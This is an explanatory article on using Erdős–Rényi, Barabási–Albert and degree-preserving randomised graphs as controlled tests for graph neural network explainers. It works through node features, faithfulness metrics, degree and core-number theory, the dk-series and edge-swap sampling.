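# Random graph families as controlled tests for explanations of graph neural networks

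## Why explanation methods are tested on graphs with a known origin

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and an airline map as a graph with airports as nodes and routes as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each node, updates each vector using those of the neighbouring nodes, and predicts something about a node, an edge or the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

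A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions without giving reasons for them, so researchers have built explainers, methods that score the nodes, edges or input features behind a trained model's prediction. Explainers are hard to check because nobody knows the right scores beforehand. One way to address this is to train the model on graphs generated by a known random process. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GNNs to distinguish two classic kinds of random graph, and then differently randomised versions of four real networks. They compared the explainer's scores with the differences between the classes expected from network theory.

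### Four numbers that describe a node

The graphs in that study carry no data beyond their edges, so Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov computed four structural numbers for every node and fed them to the model as input features. All four are easy to work out by hand on a graph with five nodes and five edges:

```
B
| \
|  A --- D --- E
| /
C
```

A node's degree is the number of edges connected to it. Node A has degree 3. The degree distribution is the share of nodes with each degree. Here, one fifth of the nodes have degree 1, three fifths have degree 2 and one fifth have degree 3.

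The average neighbour degree is the mean degree of a node's neighbours. B's neighbours, A and C, have degrees 3 and 2, so B's average neighbour degree is 2.5.

A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge. For a node with *k* neighbours and *L* edges among them, it equals 2*L* / (*k*(*k* − 1)). A's three neighbours form three pairs, and only B and C share an edge, so A's coefficient is 1/3. E has only one neighbour and therefore no pairs, so by convention its coefficient is 0.

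A node's core number is the largest *k* for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least *k* neighbours inside that subgraph. We can find the nodes with core number 2 or more by repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than two neighbours until no such nodes remain. Here, E is deleted first, which leaves D with only A as a neighbour, so D is deleted next. The triangle A, B, C remains, so D has core number 1 even though its degree is 2.

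| Node | Degree | Average neighbour degree | Clustering coefficient | Core number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### From node features to one prediction per graph

Most GNNs work by message passing, a framework that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, drew up to cover several earlier models at once. One layer of it computes, for every node *u*,

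$$h_u^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\left(h_u^{(k)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_v^{(k)} : v \in N(u)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the vector at node *u* after *k* layers, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The initial vector $h_u^{(0)}$ holds the four numbers from the table. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' vectors into one, and its result must not depend on their order. UPDATE combines that result with the node's own vector. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. Each layer lets a node's vector depend on nodes one step further away. In the drawn graph, E's vector depends on D after one layer, on A after two, and on B and C after three.

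The three architectures in Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's study differ in how they aggregate the vectors of a node and its neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN), from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), scales each vector down according to the degrees of the two nodes involved, then adds them up. A graph attention network (GAT), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues introduced in *Graph Attention Networks* (2017), replaces that fixed scaling with weights computed from the features of the two nodes. A graph isomorphism network (GIN), from *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), sums the neighbours' vectors without scaling them, adds the node's own vector times a learnable factor, and passes the total through a small neural network.

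The choice between a sum and a mean matters even on a graph of five nodes. A's neighbours have degrees 2, 2 and 2; D's have 3 and 1; E's only neighbour has 2. The mean is 2 in every case, so a model that averaged degrees could not tell these neighbourhoods apart, whereas the sums are 6, 4 and 2. Different neighbourhoods can also have the same sum (3 + 1 equals 2 + 2), but *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* proves that a sum can separate any two different collections of neighbours if a suitable function transforms each vector first, a guarantee that averaging lacks.

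The last layer outputs one vector per node, but classifying a graph requires one vector for the whole graph. Mean pooling produces it by averaging the node vectors. Applied directly to the table above, it gives (2, 2.2, 0.47, 1.6), and it would give four numbers for a graph of any size. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov pooled after every layer and concatenated the results, so that the final prediction could use early layers as well as late ones.

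### What an explainer returns

An explanation is usually a mask, a set of scores for parts of the input. In PyTorch Geometric (PyG), the software library that Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov used, an edge mask holds one score per edge, and a node mask can hold one score per node, one per feature, or one for each feature at each node, according to PyG's *torch_geometric.explain*. For the drawn graph, an edge mask has five scores, and a node mask has five node scores, four feature scores, or twenty scores for single features at single nodes.

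Explainers differ in which of these they can produce. GNNExplainer, which searches for masks that preserve the model's prediction, scores both edges and features. PGExplainer scores only edges, and according to PyG's *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, the library raises an error if a user asks it for node scores. GNN-LRP scores walks, which are chains of edges. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* by Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) lists gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, that also score node features. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov therefore overstated their reason for choosing GNNExplainer, which was that other methods score only subgraphs.

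For each graph, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov averaged the feature scores over all nodes, which gave four feature importances between 0 and 1. These are a coarse summary. For example, an importance of 0.8 for degree would not show whether the model responds to a few very high degrees or to the absence of low ones, or which class a high degree makes the model more likely to predict.

### The model and the phenomenon

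Such scores might measure how well an explanation accounts for a particular network's prediction, or how well it accounts for why the true label is what it is. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a proposal for systematically evaluating GNN explainers, introduced this distinction between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon. PyG implements it as a setting that determines whether the explainer computes its loss against the model's output or the target label.

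When a model classifies a graph correctly, the predicted label and the true label are the same, so switching from one to the other changes little. This was the case in Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov's experiments, where every model reached 100% accuracy. But a correct label doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Suppose two families of graphs differ, according to theory, in their degree distribution, and that this difference also shifts the core numbers. A model could separate the families perfectly using core numbers alone. An explainer that gave degree the top score would then misdescribe the model, even though its explanation matched the theory.

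This explainer lacks faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model uses rather than what a person expects it to use. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, discusses faithfulness alongside plausibility, which is agreement with human judgement, and adds that human evaluation can be very subjective. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a faithful account of a model that works in a strange way will seem implausible.

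Faithfulness is measurable to some extent without any reference answer. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, keep only the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest (the top quarter, in their experiments), run the model again and compare the two sets of class probabilities. Their unfaithfulness score is

$$1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f(S)\,\|\,f(S'))}$$

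where $f(S)$ and $f(S')$ are the model's probabilities on the full and the reduced input, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the probabilities do not move, the score is 0. If they move from 90/10 to 60/40, it is about 0.20.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) test explainers in *Measuring What Matters* by deleting edges one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and counting how often the model's output falls further than it does with random deletion. If an explainer does no better than random order, its scores provide no information specific to the model.

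Both procedures have weaknesses. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for GNN explainers, points out that the whole input is a perfectly faithful explanation. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the size of the explanation. Deleting half the edges of a random graph also halves its average degree, which may leave the model with an input unlike anything in its training data. Its output is then uncertain evidence about how it handled the original graph.

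### Why real data rarely come with the right answer

Comparing an explanation directly with the correct one would avoid these difficulties, but the correct explanation is usually unknown. Even *GInX-Eval* (2023), which has reference answers for most of its six datasets, has none for the molecular dataset BBBP. Molecules are the easier case, since chemists sometimes know which group of atoms is responsible for a property. For a social network or a map of protein interactions, it is often unclear what a correct explanation would look like.

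Even when chemists know an explanation for a molecule's label, it may not be the only one. In MUTAG, a standard collection of molecules labelled for mutagenicity, Agarwal and colleagues count carbon rings with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group as valid explanations. They also point out that a trained model may capture only one of several sufficient reasons, or an entirely different one. Comparing an explainer's output with the chemists' answer then penalises the explainer for describing the model correctly. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking about.

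So the experimenter knows neither why the label is true nor what the model used. A synthetic generator solves the first problem, because the experimenter writes the program that produces the graphs and assigns their labels, and so knows the cause of each label. But the model may have used something else to predict the label, so that cause isn't necessarily the answer the explainer should return.

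*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) shows that knowing how a graph was generated is not enough to determine the correct explanation of a model's prediction. In the benchmark it examines, the generator attaches a "house", a square with a triangle on top, to a larger graph, and the house serves as the reference answer. For several types of node, however, the square or the triangle alone also led the model to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with similarly low uncertainty. An explainer that returned only the triangle would score lower against the house, even though the triangle was enough for the model. The paper proposes searching for the best small pattern for each trained GNN and using that as the reference.

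*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* criticises the practice of testing explanations against known answers. Agarwal and colleagues built a generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid the pitfalls they take from that critique: redundant explanations, models too weak to have learned the intended rule, and answers that a trivial guess would find. A careful generator can do a lot about redundant and trivial answers, but it cannot ensure that a model learns the intended rule, and even perfect accuracy shows only that the model learned some rule that works. Nerini and colleagues conclude that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, and they use no planted answers.

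Controlling the graph generator narrows down what the model could have used, though it does not reveal what the model did use. If a feature has the same distribution in both classes, it cannot separate them on its own, so a high importance score for it needs explaining. Real data rarely allow this inference, because nobody has a full list of the ways in which the classes differ.

### Two ways to build the test

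In graph-family classification, each class is a random process, and the model predicts which process produced a whole graph. The processes may be textbook models such as the Erdős–Rényi graph, which places edges uniformly at random between a fixed set of nodes, and the Barabási–Albert graph, which grows node by node and favours nodes that already have many edges. They may also be rewirings of a real network that preserve more or less of its degree statistics. The classes differ in the statistics of the entire graph, and this design provides a list of the properties that separate them to compare with an explainer's feature scores.

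In the planted-pattern design, the experimenter inserts a small subgraph, such as the house motif, into a random graph, and that subgraph determines the label. The correct explanation is therefore the subgraph's nodes and edges, which can be compared with an explainer's node or edge scores.

An explanation is far easier to score when the pattern was planted. Agarwal and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of elements shared by the explanation and the reference by the number that appear in either. Suppose the triangle A, B, C in the drawn graph is the planted pattern, and an explainer picks out the edges A–B, A–C and A–D. Two edges match and four appear in at least one of the two sets, so the score is 0.5.

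Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov note that no specific subgraph in their synthetic graphs contains enough information for the decision. No individual edge is therefore right or wrong, which is why they turned to feature scores. Those scores have to be judged against network theory, which can establish that two graph families differ in their degree distribution but not that degree should have an importance of 0.9 and core number 0.2.

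## How Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs are built and how they differ

Network theory can say a good deal about how Erdős–Rényi (ER) and Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs differ, because both come from short generating rules.

### Erdős–Rényi graphs

Erdős and Rényi (1959), in *On random graphs I*, considered all graphs with *N* labelled nodes and *M* edges and gave each the same probability. This model is now written G(*N*, *M*). In practice, a program can draw such a graph in three steps:

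1. Start with *N* nodes and no edges.
2. Choose one of the pairs that have no edge yet, all with equal probability, and join it.
3. Repeat until the graph has *M* edges.

A second paper, *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (Erdős and Rényi, 1960), also describes a version that joins each pair of nodes with probability *p*, independently of the other pairs. People often credit this version, G(*N*, *p*), to Gilbert's *Random Graphs* (1959). The number of edges varies from graph to graph, but setting *p* to *M* divided by the number of pairs, *N*(*N* − 1)/2, gives *M* edges on average. With 300 nodes there are 44,850 pairs, so an average of 891 edges requires *p* ≈ 0.0199, and the actual number typically differs from 891 by about 30.

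The choice of ER version can matter in a classification test, although it makes no essential difference to many of the properties that Erdős and Rényi studied. BA graphs with given settings always have the same number of edges, so an ER graph with a different number, such as 850 or 930, would be recognisable from its edge count alone. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov used G(*N*, *M*), which removes this clue as long as *M* equals the number of edges in the BA graphs.

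The degree distribution is easiest to see in G(*N*, *p*). Each node has *N* − 1 possible edges, and each exists with probability *p*, so the degree follows a binomial distribution. For large *N* and a fixed mean degree λ = *p*(*N* − 1), this approaches the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{N-1}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-1-k} \approx \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Degrees therefore cluster around the mean. With λ = 5.94, about 86% of nodes have between 3 and 9 edges.

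The procedure can produce a disconnected graph. The main result of the 1959 paper is that if *M* = ½*N* ln *N* + *cN*, the probability that the graph is connected tends to exp(−e^(−2*c*)) as *N* grows. For 300 nodes and 891 edges, *c* is about 0.12 and the formula gives 45%. So a little over half of these ER graphs should be disconnected, usually because a single node has no edges.

### Barabási–Albert graphs

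The model of Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, also takes three steps:

1. Start with a small number *m*₀ of nodes.
2. Add one node with *m* edges, where *m* is at most *m*₀, and link it to *m* different existing nodes. The probability of choosing node *i* is proportional to its degree: Π(*kᵢ*) = *kᵢ* / Σ*ⱼkⱼ*.
3. Repeat step 2 until the graph has the desired size.

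According to Barabási and Albert, the graph has *m*₀ + *t* nodes and *mt* edges after *t* additions, which implies that no edges connect the starting nodes. The rule in step 2 is then undefined for the first addition, since all degrees are zero. Setting *m*₀ = *m* avoids the problem because the first new node must link to every starting node.

With *m* = 3 and 300 nodes in total, the generator adds 297 nodes and 891 edges, for a mean degree of 2 × 891 / 300 = 5.94. The edge count depends slightly on the starting graph, and would be 894 with four starting nodes that all link to one another. This difference is negligible in a graph with a million nodes, but someone matching edge counts at *N* = 300 has to check it.

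The Barabási–Albert model combines growth and preferential attachment, and Barabási and Albert removed each in turn. Without preferential attachment, new nodes chose their targets with equal probability, and the share of nodes with degree *k* fell exponentially with *k*, so large hubs disappeared. When they kept preferential attachment but fixed the number of nodes, the degree distribution followed a power law at first but kept changing as edges accumulated, until every node was linked to every other.

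A power-law degree distribution also requires the attachment probability to be proportional to degree. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz let this probability grow as *k*^γ, where *k* is a node's degree. For γ below 1, they found that the degree distribution is a stretched exponential, which falls off faster than any power law.

### Where the exponent 3 comes from

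The degrees in a graph with *mt* edges add up to 2*mt*. Each new node brings *m* edges, so a node of degree *k* gains edges at a rate of *m* × *k*/(2*mt*) = *k*/(2*t*) per step. If node *i* arrived at step *tᵢ* with *m* edges, then

$$\frac{\partial k_i}{\partial t} = \frac{k_i}{2t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k_i(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{1/2}$$

Older nodes have more edges. By this formula, a node has degree above *k* only if it arrived before step *m*²*t*/*k*². Arrivals are evenly spaced, so the share of such nodes is about *m*²/*k*², and differentiating gives the density that Barabási and Albert report:

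$$P(k) = \frac{2m^2}{k^3}$$

The exponent is 3 for any *m*. Their simulations, with *m*₀ = *m* = 5 and up to 200,000 steps, gave 2.9 ± 0.1.

This derivation treats degree as a continuous quantity and assumes that all nodes of the same age have the same degree. Counting the nodes of each degree avoids both assumptions. Krapivsky and colleagues used rate equations of this kind for growing networks, and the review *Evolution of networks* obtains the exponent 3 from a similar master equation. In each step, an average of *kP*(*k*)/2 nodes move from degree *k* to degree *k* + 1. For the shares to stay constant as the graph grows, they must satisfy

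$$P(k) = \frac{(k-1)P(k-1) - kP(k)}{2} \ \ (k > m), \qquad P(m) = 1 - \frac{mP(m)}{2}$$

The second equation gives *P*(*m*) = 2/(*m* + 2). The first gives *P*(*k*) = *P*(*k* − 1) × (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 2). Multiplying up from *m* yields

$$P(k) = \frac{2m(m+1)}{k(k+1)(k+2)}$$

For *m* = 3, this puts 40% of nodes at degree 3, 20% at degree 4 and 11% at degree 5. The tail still has exponent 3, but it approaches 24/*k*³ instead of the continuous version's 18/*k*³, and this difference affects the average neighbour degree.

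### Degrees and hubs at *N* = 300

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov generated graphs with *N* = 300 and *m* = 3. Most of the numbers below are calculated for graphs of that size, with 891 edges in both families. Several come from formulas that are exact only for very large graphs, so the values for individual graphs will vary around them.

The families differ at both ends of the degree distribution. In the ER graph, about 6.2% of nodes, or 19 out of 300, have fewer than three edges (the Poisson approximation gives 6.5%). In the BA graph, every added node begins with three edges, so only the three starting nodes can have fewer. Each of those has one edge after the first addition and usually gains more.

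Hubs are at the other end. *Characterization of complex networks*, a survey of network measurements, describes them as nodes linked to a significant fraction of all the edges. The share of BA nodes with degree *k* or more is 12/(*k*(*k* + 1)) for *m* = 3, so about 15 nodes should have at least 15 edges. Only about one in three ER graphs of the same size has any node with that many edges, and the largest degree is usually 13 to 15. In the BA graph, the formula for *kᵢ*(*t*) gives the first added node 3 × √297 ≈ 52 edges. This is somewhat too high because a new node can link to the same hub only once, but the largest degree is typically between 40 and 55.

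Degrees from 3 to 50 span little more than a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to show a clean power law. At this graph size, the hubs and the many nodes of degree 3 distinguish the families more easily than an exponent does.

### Average neighbour degree

Following a random edge leads to a high-degree node more often than picking a random node does, because high-degree nodes have more edges. The mean degree of the node at the end of a random edge is ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩, the mean of the squared degree divided by the mean degree. This equals λ + 1 for a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and is about 6.9 for the ER graph with 300 nodes.

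For the BA graph we need the sum of squared degrees, *S*. When a node of degree *k* gains an edge, its square rises by 2*k* + 1, and the new node contributes *m*². Averaging over the attachment rule gives

$$S(t+1) = S(t)\left(1 + \frac{1}{t}\right) + m(m+1)$$

With *S*(1) = 12 and *m* = 3, the solution is *S*(*t*) = 12*t*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*). At *t* = 297 this is about 22,400, and dividing by the total degree of 1,782 gives 12.5. A new node's three targets must be different, which slows the growth of the earliest hubs and lowers the result by roughly 1. Averaging over nodes, as the input feature does, raises it slightly, so 12 is a reasonable round figure.

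The continuous law 2*m*²/*k*³ underestimates the tail, so it would give only (*m*/2) ln *N* ≈ 8.6. Under either version of the law, the BA value grows with the logarithm of *N* while the ER value stays near λ + 1, so the gap between the families widens in larger graphs.

This difference arises from the hubs alone, because a few nodes with dozens of edges appear in the neighbourhoods of many others. It does not require degree correlations, which are tendencies of high-degree nodes to link to or avoid each other. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov describe both families as uncorrelated, which is correct for ER graphs and nearly so for BA graphs. For a BA graph of 300 nodes, a rough calculation gives a weak negative correlation, meaning that hubs link to each other somewhat less often than their degrees would suggest.

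### Clustering

In an ER graph, two neighbours of a node are no more likely to be joined than any other pair, so the clustering coefficient is about *p*, or 0.02. The graph has 4,455,100 possible triangles, each present with probability close to *p*³, so it contains 35 triangles on average.

In a BA graph, an added node closes a triangle whenever two of its targets already share an edge. Both targets tend to have high degree, which makes an edge between them more likely. If degrees were uncorrelated, two nodes with about 12 edges each would be joined with probability 12 × 12 / 1,782 ≈ 0.08. The weak negative correlation between degrees reduces this, and a rough estimate for the average clustering coefficient is 0.06 to 0.07, about three times the ER value.

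Other definitions of clustering give different values. One common measure for a whole graph is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples (paths of two edges). This measure gives hubs more weight, and hubs have low clustering, so its value for the BA graph is about 0.04.

Clustering is low in both families and approaches zero as the graphs grow, but at 300 nodes it still differs between them. An ER graph of this size has 35 triangles on average, give or take about 6, whereas a BA graph should have around 100 or more, so counting triangles would separate most graphs correctly. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, however, call both families unclustered and therefore expected clustering to receive a low importance score.

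### Core numbers

The two families differ in core number, for a reason that has little to do with hubs. A BA graph built with *m* = 3 cannot contain a 4-core, which is a subgraph where every node has at least four neighbours inside the subgraph. In any subgraph of a BA graph, the youngest node's neighbours are all older, and it formed only three links to older nodes when it arrived, so it has at most three neighbours in the subgraph.

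Every added node also has at least three edges. If the starting nodes do too, the whole graph is a 3-core and every node has core number exactly 3. A hub with 50 edges then has the same core number as the last node added. A starting node with only one or two edges has a lower core number, but this rarely affects many other nodes. A densely linked starting graph could push core numbers above 3. For example, five starting nodes that all link to each other form a 4-core.

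This argument does not depend on preferential attachment, so it also holds for the variant in which Barabási and Albert kept growth but chose targets with equal probability. Growth therefore produces the constant core number and the minimum degree of 3, while preferential attachment produces the largest hubs. Comparing ER and BA graphs changes both growth and preferential attachment.

In ER graphs, core numbers vary from node to node. Pittel, Spencer and Wormald found in 1996 at what density a *k*-core appears in a large random graph and how many nodes it contains, as Riordan (2007), in *The k-core and branching processes*, recounts. The size can be worked out by following edges outwards. Let *q* be the probability that a node at the end of an edge belongs to the core, given that the node we came from does. It needs at least *k* − 1 further neighbours in the core, and the number of such neighbours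 is approximately Poisson with mean λ*q*. This gives

$$q = \Pr[\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda q) \ge k-1], \qquad \text{share in the } k\text{-core} = \Pr[\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda q) \ge k]$$

where *q* is the largest solution of the first equation. For λ = 5.94 and *k* = 4, *q* is about 0.90 and the share is 78%. The same calculation puts 93% of nodes in the 3-core, 98% in the 2-core and 99.7% in the 1-core. A node with core number *c* belongs to *c* of these nested cores, so adding the four shares gives the mean core number, 3.69.

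*Asymptotic normality of the k-core in random graphs* states that a *k*-core emerges when the number of edges passes *cₖN*/2, where *cₖ* is a constant that depends on *k*. Solving the equation above gives *c*₄ ≈ 5.15 and *c*₅ ≈ 6.80, so for 300 nodes the thresholds are about 770 edges for a 4-core and 1,020 for a 5-core. An Erdős–Rényi graph with 891 edges should therefore have a 4-core but no 5-core.

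The ER graph therefore has the higher mean core number, even though the BA graph has all the large hubs. Most ER nodes have core number 4, about 15% have 3, and about 7% have a lower one.

### Path lengths and the full comparison

Hubs also shorten the paths through a graph. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov found that the diameter, the longest shortest path between any two nodes, was 6 to 9 for their ER graphs and 5 to 6 for their BA graphs. (For an ER graph with isolated nodes, a finite diameter can only refer to its connected part.) Within one or two steps, however, nodes in their ER graphs reached more of the graph than nodes in their BA graphs, plausibly because a typical BA node has only three or four neighbours. The number of reachable nodes in BA graphs then jumps between two and three steps, once most paths have passed through a hub.

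| Property (*N* = 300, 891 edges) | ER | BA (*m* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| Nodes with degree below 3 | about 19 | 0, rarely 1 or more |
| Nodes with degree 15 or more | 0 or 1 | about 15 |
| Largest degree | 13 to 15 | 40 to 55 |
| Average neighbour degree | 6.9 | about 12 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Mean core number | 3.7 | 3 |
| Probability of being connected | about 45% | 100% |
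| Diameter, as measured by Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov | 6 to 9 | 5 to 6 |

In *Understanding the Representation Power of Graph Neural Networks in Learning Graph Topology*, Dehmamy, Barabási and Yu (2019) call telling generating processes apart a notoriously difficult problem for small graphs. But with 300 nodes and these settings, several properties separate the two families.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov name the degree distribution as the main difference and expected that degree would be the most important feature. The other three features differ sharply too, and not all of their differences follow from the degree distribution. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that networks grown by preferential attachment differ significantly from random graphs with a power-law degree distribution. Core numbers are an example, since the absence of 4-cores in the Barabási–Albert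 graphs depends on the order in which the nodes arrived and cannot be deduced from the degrees alone.

Network theory therefore does not imply that a classifier has to use degree in particular. When the edge counts match, degree is the only one of the four features whose average over all nodes is identical in the two families. The families then differ in degree only in how the values spread around the average of 5.94.

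## Randomising a network while keeping its degrees

ER and BA graphs differ in all four input features, so any of them could explain why a model separates the two families. A more controlled comparison keeps some properties fixed and randomises the rest.

Such controls are much older than graph neural networks. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes an example that Moreno and Jennings published in 1938. Each of 26 children at a girls' training school had named three preferred dining partners. Moreno and Jennings compared the resulting network with seven that they had randomised by hand, keeping three choices per child. They could then tell which features of the real network did not result simply from each child choosing three people.

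*Quantifying randomness in real networks* (Orsini, Mitrović Dankulov et al., 2015) gives the general argument. If a network has properties X and Y, and almost every network with Y also has X, then X needs no separate explanation. For example, one network of areas in the primate cortex has 66% of all possible edges, and any network that dense has short paths and high clustering. To test for such a dependence, we can generate many graphs that have Y but are otherwise random, then check whether X is typical of them. If it isn't, Y does not explain X, though some other property might.

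Mitrović Dankulov, a co-author of the 2015 paper, later used such graphs as classes in the study with Cvetković.

### The dk-series

It is not obvious which statistics a control should keep. Many studies keep the degree distribution, but Orsini and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to prefer this choice. They instead use a series of controls that keep progressively more of the network's structure. Mahadevan, Krioukov and colleagues introduced this series in 2006, in *Systematic Topology Analysis and Generation Using Degree Correlations*, to generate realistic maps of the Internet.

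The dk-distribution of a network counts its connected subgraphs with *d* nodes, with each node labelled by its degree in the whole network. A dk-random graph is a uniformly random choice from all graphs with the same dk-distribution. The first levels are:

- **0k** keeps the average degree. With a fixed number of nodes, this fixes the number of edges, so 0k-random graphs are the G(*N*, *M*) graphs of Erdős and Rényi.
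- **1k** keeps the number of nodes of each degree.
- **2k** keeps the number of edges between nodes of each pair of degrees, which is the joint degree distribution.
- **3k** keeps the number of triangles and wedges for each combination of degrees. A wedge is a node with two neighbours that do not share an edge.

Orsini and colleagues illustrate the series with a graph of four nodes, which is the five-node graph from the first section without node E:

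```
B
| \
|  A --- D
| /
C
```

| Level | What it records for this graph |
|---|---|
| 0k | average degree 2 |
| 1k | one node of degree 3, two of degree 2, one of degree 1 |
| 2k | one edge joining degrees 2 and 2, two joining 2 and 3, one joining 3 and 1 |
| 3k | one triangle with degrees 2, 2 and 3; two wedges with degree 3 in the middle and degrees 2 and 1 at the ends |
| 4k | the graph itself |

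Each level contains all the information in the levels below it, a property Orsini and colleagues call inclusiveness. For instance, the 2k row determines the number of nodes of degree 2. The edge between degrees 2 and 2 has two ends at nodes of degree 2, and the two edges between degrees 2 and 3 have one each. Each node of degree 2 has two of these four ends, so there are two such nodes.

Inclusiveness depends on the degree labels. A star with four leaves and a square with one extra node attached to a corner both have five nodes, six wedges and no triangles, but the star has four edges and the other graph has five. Counts of wedges and triangles without degree labels therefore do not even determine the average degree.

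The series also converges to the original graph, which is the only one left when *d* equals the number of nodes. Small graphs reach this point sooner. Four nodes with average degree 2 can form either the graph above or a square, and the degree distribution rules out the square, so 1k already determines this graph. The five-node graph from the first section needs 2k, and a hexagon needs 3k, as the next examples show.

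Graphs at a given level match the chosen statistics exactly. Mahadevan and colleagues also tried a method that matches them only on average, but many nodes that should have had degree 1 had no edges. In a classification test, such errors could reveal which class a graph belongs to.

Orsini and colleagues also use two levels between 2k and 3k, because 3k-random graphs proved impractical to generate. Both keep the joint degree distribution. The 2.1k level also keeps the network's average clustering coefficient, and the 2.5k level keeps the average clustering coefficient of the nodes of each degree.

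These levels control the four input features from the first section to different extents. 1k fixes the degrees. 2k also fixes the graph's mean of the average neighbour degree, though the values at individual nodes can change. The mean stays fixed because an edge between nodes of degrees *j* and *k* always adds *j*/*k* + *k*/*j* to the sum over nodes. 2.1k and 2.5k fix the mean clustering coefficient, but none of these levels fixes the core numbers exactly.

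### Edge swaps

A program can produce a 0k-random version of a network by repeatedly deleting a random edge and joining a random pair of nodes that have no edge yet. Keeping every degree requires moving two edges at once. Fosdick and colleagues trace this edge swap back to Petersen in 1891, and Orsini and colleagues build on a version that Maslov, Sneppen and co-workers applied to the Internet in 2004. To sample simple graphs, which have no self-loops or double edges, the algorithm runs as follows:

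1. Pick two edges at random, *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*.
2. Choose at random between the two ways of re-pairing their ends: *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*, or *a*–*c* and *b*–*d*.
3. If a new edge would join a node to itself (a self-loop) or duplicate an existing edge, reject the swap and keep the current graph, but count the step.
4. Otherwise, replace the two old edges with the new ones.
5. Repeat many times.

Each node involved loses one edge end and gains one, so its degree stays the same.

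Replacing the edges 3–4 and 6–1 of the hexagon 1-2-3-4-5-6 with 3–1 and 6–4 produces two separate triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. The average degree is still 2, all six nodes still have degree 2, and all six edges still join nodes of degree 2, so the 0k, 1k and 2k statistics are unchanged. But the swap replaces the hexagon's six wedges with two triangles, which raises the clustering coefficient of every node from 0 to 1. The other three features do not change at any node, so a model that uses the four features to distinguish these graphs must be using clustering.

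A swap in the five-node graph has almost the opposite effect. Its edges are A–B, A–C, B–C, A–D and D–E. Replacing A–C and D–E with A–E and D–C produces the square A-B-C-D, with E attached to A. The degrees are the same as before, but the other three features change:

| Mean over the five nodes | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 2 |
| Average neighbour degree | 2.2 | 2.33 |
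| Clustering coefficient | 0.47 | 0 |
| Core number | 1.6 | 1.8 |

This swap also changes the joint degree distribution, since the node of degree 1 now has a neighbour of degree 3 instead of 2.

A restricted swap avoids this. It requires *a* and *c* to have the same degree *k*, and replaces *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* with *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*. Before and after the swap, one edge joins a node of degree *k* to *b* and the other joins a node of degree *k* to *d*, so the 2k statistics don't change. In the five-node graph, B and D both have degree 2, so we can replace B–C and D–E with B–E and D–C. This swaps the positions of B and D but leaves the graph's shape unchanged. No other shape has the same joint degree distribution, so the 2k statistics determine this one.

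### Joining half-edges

A program can also build a graph from its degrees alone. It gives each node as many half-edges as its degree, then joins random pairs of half-edges until none remain. Bollobás called each complete pairing a configuration, which gave the configuration model its name. Fosdick and colleagues use the name for any uniform distribution over graphs with given degrees, whatever the sampling method.

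The pairing can create self-loops and double edges. Six nodes of degree 2 have twelve half-edges, which can be paired in 10,395 ways, and only 4,480 of these (43%) give a simple graph. Every simple graph comes from the same number of pairings, here 64, so starting again whenever a self-loop or double edge appears produces a uniform sample of simple graphs.

Restarting soon becomes impractical. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset, 2021) cites an estimate of about 10 billion attempts to get a simple graph when the graph is large and every node has degree 10. Hubs make self-loops and double edges more likely. With the degrees of the BA graph from the previous section, a random pairing contains five or six self-loops and around thirty double edges on average, so a simple graph would almost never appear.

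A common shortcut is to delete the self-loops and merge the double edges. Dutta and colleagues warn that this biases the sample, because high-degree nodes have more of these edges. It also lowers the degrees the procedure was meant to preserve, mostly at these nodes.

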